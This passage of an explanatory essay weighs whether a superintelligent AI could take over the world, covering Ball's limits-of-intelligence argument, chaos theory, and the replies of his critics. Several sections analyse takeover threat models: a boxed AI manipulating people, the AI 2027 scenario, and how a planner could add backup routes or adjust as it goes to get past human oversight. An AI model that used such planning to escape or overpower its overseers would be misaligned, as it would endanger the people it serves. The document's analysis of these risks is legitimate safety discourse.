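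But this is an average, and they expect the effect to be growing. Suppose the first 10 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 brought the total to 4 times. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last 6 points would be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. So even if the estimate is correct, we can't tell from it which side of the threshold the companies are on now.

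Cunningham and colleagues also collect other signs of a speed-up, mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

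These figures all point the same way, but none measures discoveries. Extra code can be bad, and OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending rather than its results. People also misjudge their own productivity, which is a good reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

Thorstad's slow steps could still delay the loop. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments, which need chips however clever the researcher is. AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Better models bring in revenue that buys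 more chips, but that loop is slower. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for such delays and for only part of each gain returning to research.

Cunningham and colleagues think that if progress starts to accelerate by itself, it will probably do so first in "narrow" abilities such as coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. AI systems could then become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work.

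### Ball's case against an all-powerful machine

Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump White House on AI, is sceptical about what intelligence can achieve, though he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. He doesn't think such a machine could take over the world. His essay *2023*, published in March 2026, defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent mind finds better patterns, faster and from less data.

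Ball mainly argues that some processes can't be predicted faster than they happen. He imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to get an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence has a map of the planet and must predict exactly where the rivers, lakes and oceans will be in 50 years. According to Ball, no amount of intelligence will get the answer before the 50 years are up. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this "computational irreducibility", which means that one has to work through every step to get the result.

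Irreducibility alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because a computer might carry out the steps faster than nature does even if it can't skip any. Astronomers can calculate centuries of planetary motion in far less than a century. The rivers are harder to predict because their courses could depend on every loose rock and every storm. Nobody can measure all of these or fit them into a computer, so the lack of information is as much an obstacle as the lack of shortcuts.

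Ball also argues that knowledge is scattered. The chipmaker TSMC has information that would be illegal to publish under Taiwanese law, some of its know-how has never been written down, and no single employee knows all of it. The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek and resembles Hanson's view that useful innovation is spread across many people. A machine can't deduce TSMC's methods from first principles, but it might learn many of them if it worked at TSMC. This limit therefore depends on where people let AI systems work.

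Finally, experiments take time and money. Ball imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 who grows up in Aristotle's household and doubts that it would invent all of modern science in a few decades. Better ideas are of little use until someone tests them, so he wants automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once.

Ball concludes that a machine trying to take over would fail even without any safeguards, because it would need money, secret knowledge and good predictions about complex systems, and would keep running into human oversight. His argument depends on the combination of these obstacles, not on any single one. A plan with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has only about an 11% chance of success. But a good planner prepares alternatives, and with two independent ways to complete each step, the chance rises to about 66%. It would be lower if a failed first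 attempt alerted people to the plan.

Ball doesn't think AI is safe in general, and he says its misuse could be catastrophic. He would support a ban on AI development if he believed a machine could go from today's knowledge to fully working molecular engineering almost overnight. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about how much a mind can do before it has to gather new evidence from the world.

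### What chaos rules out

Chaos theory makes Ball's point about prediction more exact. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold each day, a forecast lasts for

log₁₀(largest acceptable error / initial error) days

If the initial error is a thousandth of the acceptable error, the forecast lasts three days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it to six days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it to nine, so each tenfold improvement adds one day.

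Heninger (2023) works this out for pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown 244-million-fold, which turns an atom-sized error into one of about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict only three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine more bounces.

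Neither better instruments nor greater intelligence can extend such forecasts forever. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that in a chaotic system this can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about superhuman manipulation. In one, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events that ends in the disaster the AI planned. Some aspects of human brains also seem unpredictable, so a plan like this would probably fail after a few steps.

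But chaos limits exact predictions much more than general ones. Nobody can forecast the weather in Oslo on a particular day next January, but we can safely predict that January will be colder than July. In Ball's example, the superintelligence has to predict exactly where the water will be, but it wouldn't take a superintelligence to predict whether the water will collect in the valleys.

Chaos also matters less to someone who can observe what happens and adjust. If errors grow tenfold each day but a machine takes a new measurement every morning, its error never exceeds ten times the initial measurement error. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a forum copy of the AI Impacts article, makes the related point that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. An AI that reads its users' messages every day can also correct its plan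 more easily than an AI in a box, which can't see what happens next.

### What becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested studying the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much one more worker adds to a factory's output when everything else stays the same. Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence, and what holds us back once we have plenty of it. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. The limiting factors he lists for intelligence include slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, human laws and the laws of physics.

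How much extra intelligence helps depends on the task. Suppose a mathematical proof and a new drug each take ten years today. The proof takes ten years of thinking, but the drug takes four years of thinking and six of trials.

| Project | Today | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | 10 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| Drug | 10 years | 6.4 years | Just over 6 years |

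Every increase in speed is worth having for the proof, but for the drug, the first tenfold increase saves 3.6 years and a further hundredfold increase saves less than five months.

Intelligence can also reduce the waiting, though. Suppose the six years consist of three two-year trials, each testing a different drug, and only the third drug works. A researcher who could predict this would need only the third trial. Ball's automated laboratories would save time by testing all three drugs at once. Neither method shortens a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

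Recent progress in mathematics fits this picture. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, came out in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Mathematics suits AI systems because developers can check many answers automatically during training and nobody has to wait for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such systems might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while "messier" fields move slowly.

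Which of the two kinds a field belongs to can change. If simulations of a chemical reaction become reliable enough, chemists can use them in place of some experiments, and extra intelligence becomes more useful to them. But someone first has to do enough real experiments to find out whether the simulations are reliable.

### Does a machine only have to be better than us?

Ball's critics answer that to take over the world, a machine only has to be better at it than the people who would stop it, not all-knowing or all-powerful. Every obstacle on Ball's list also hinders humans. They can't predict rivers 50 years ahead either, yet they have wiped out other species and taken over most of the planet's land.

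One reader of Ball's essay says Ball sets the bar much too high. People can build the extremely complicated machines that print computer chips, so a system that could do every job in the economy would need far less foresight than the superintelligence on the dry planet. The reader cites *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI systems take over through ordinary politics, factory building and bioweapons.

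This is a good reply to the argument from unpredictability, because in a contest a side benefits from forecasting further ahead than its opponent, even though both sides' forecasts eventually fail. An army that can forecast the weather five days ahead has a real advantage over one that can forecast only three, even if the extra two days required instruments a hundred times better. So greater intelligence can win many more battles even when it adds only a few days of forecast.

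But "better than humans" is too vague. As with the six superpowers, it matters whether the comparison is with one person or with a government, which may have AI systems of its own. A machine might also be better at planning but lack the factories, and a better plan doesn't always beat an opponent with more equipment. The reply gives no way to estimate how large an advantage the machine would need.

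Some critics fill this gap by describing a future in which AI systems already run the armed forces, the biological laboratories and a billion robots. Such systems could be dangerous without being much more intelligent than we are, because the danger would depend mainly on how much control people had given them.

The reader who mentioned chip-making machines partly agrees with Ball here. He thinks a takeover is unlikely if AI systems can't do all the work in the economy, largely because they couldn't support themselves afterwards. That work includes the parts of TSMC's operations that no single employee fully understands. A machine could learn those parts by working there long enough, but it's unclear from the reply to Ball how long that would take, or whether people would notice what it was learning in time to stop it.
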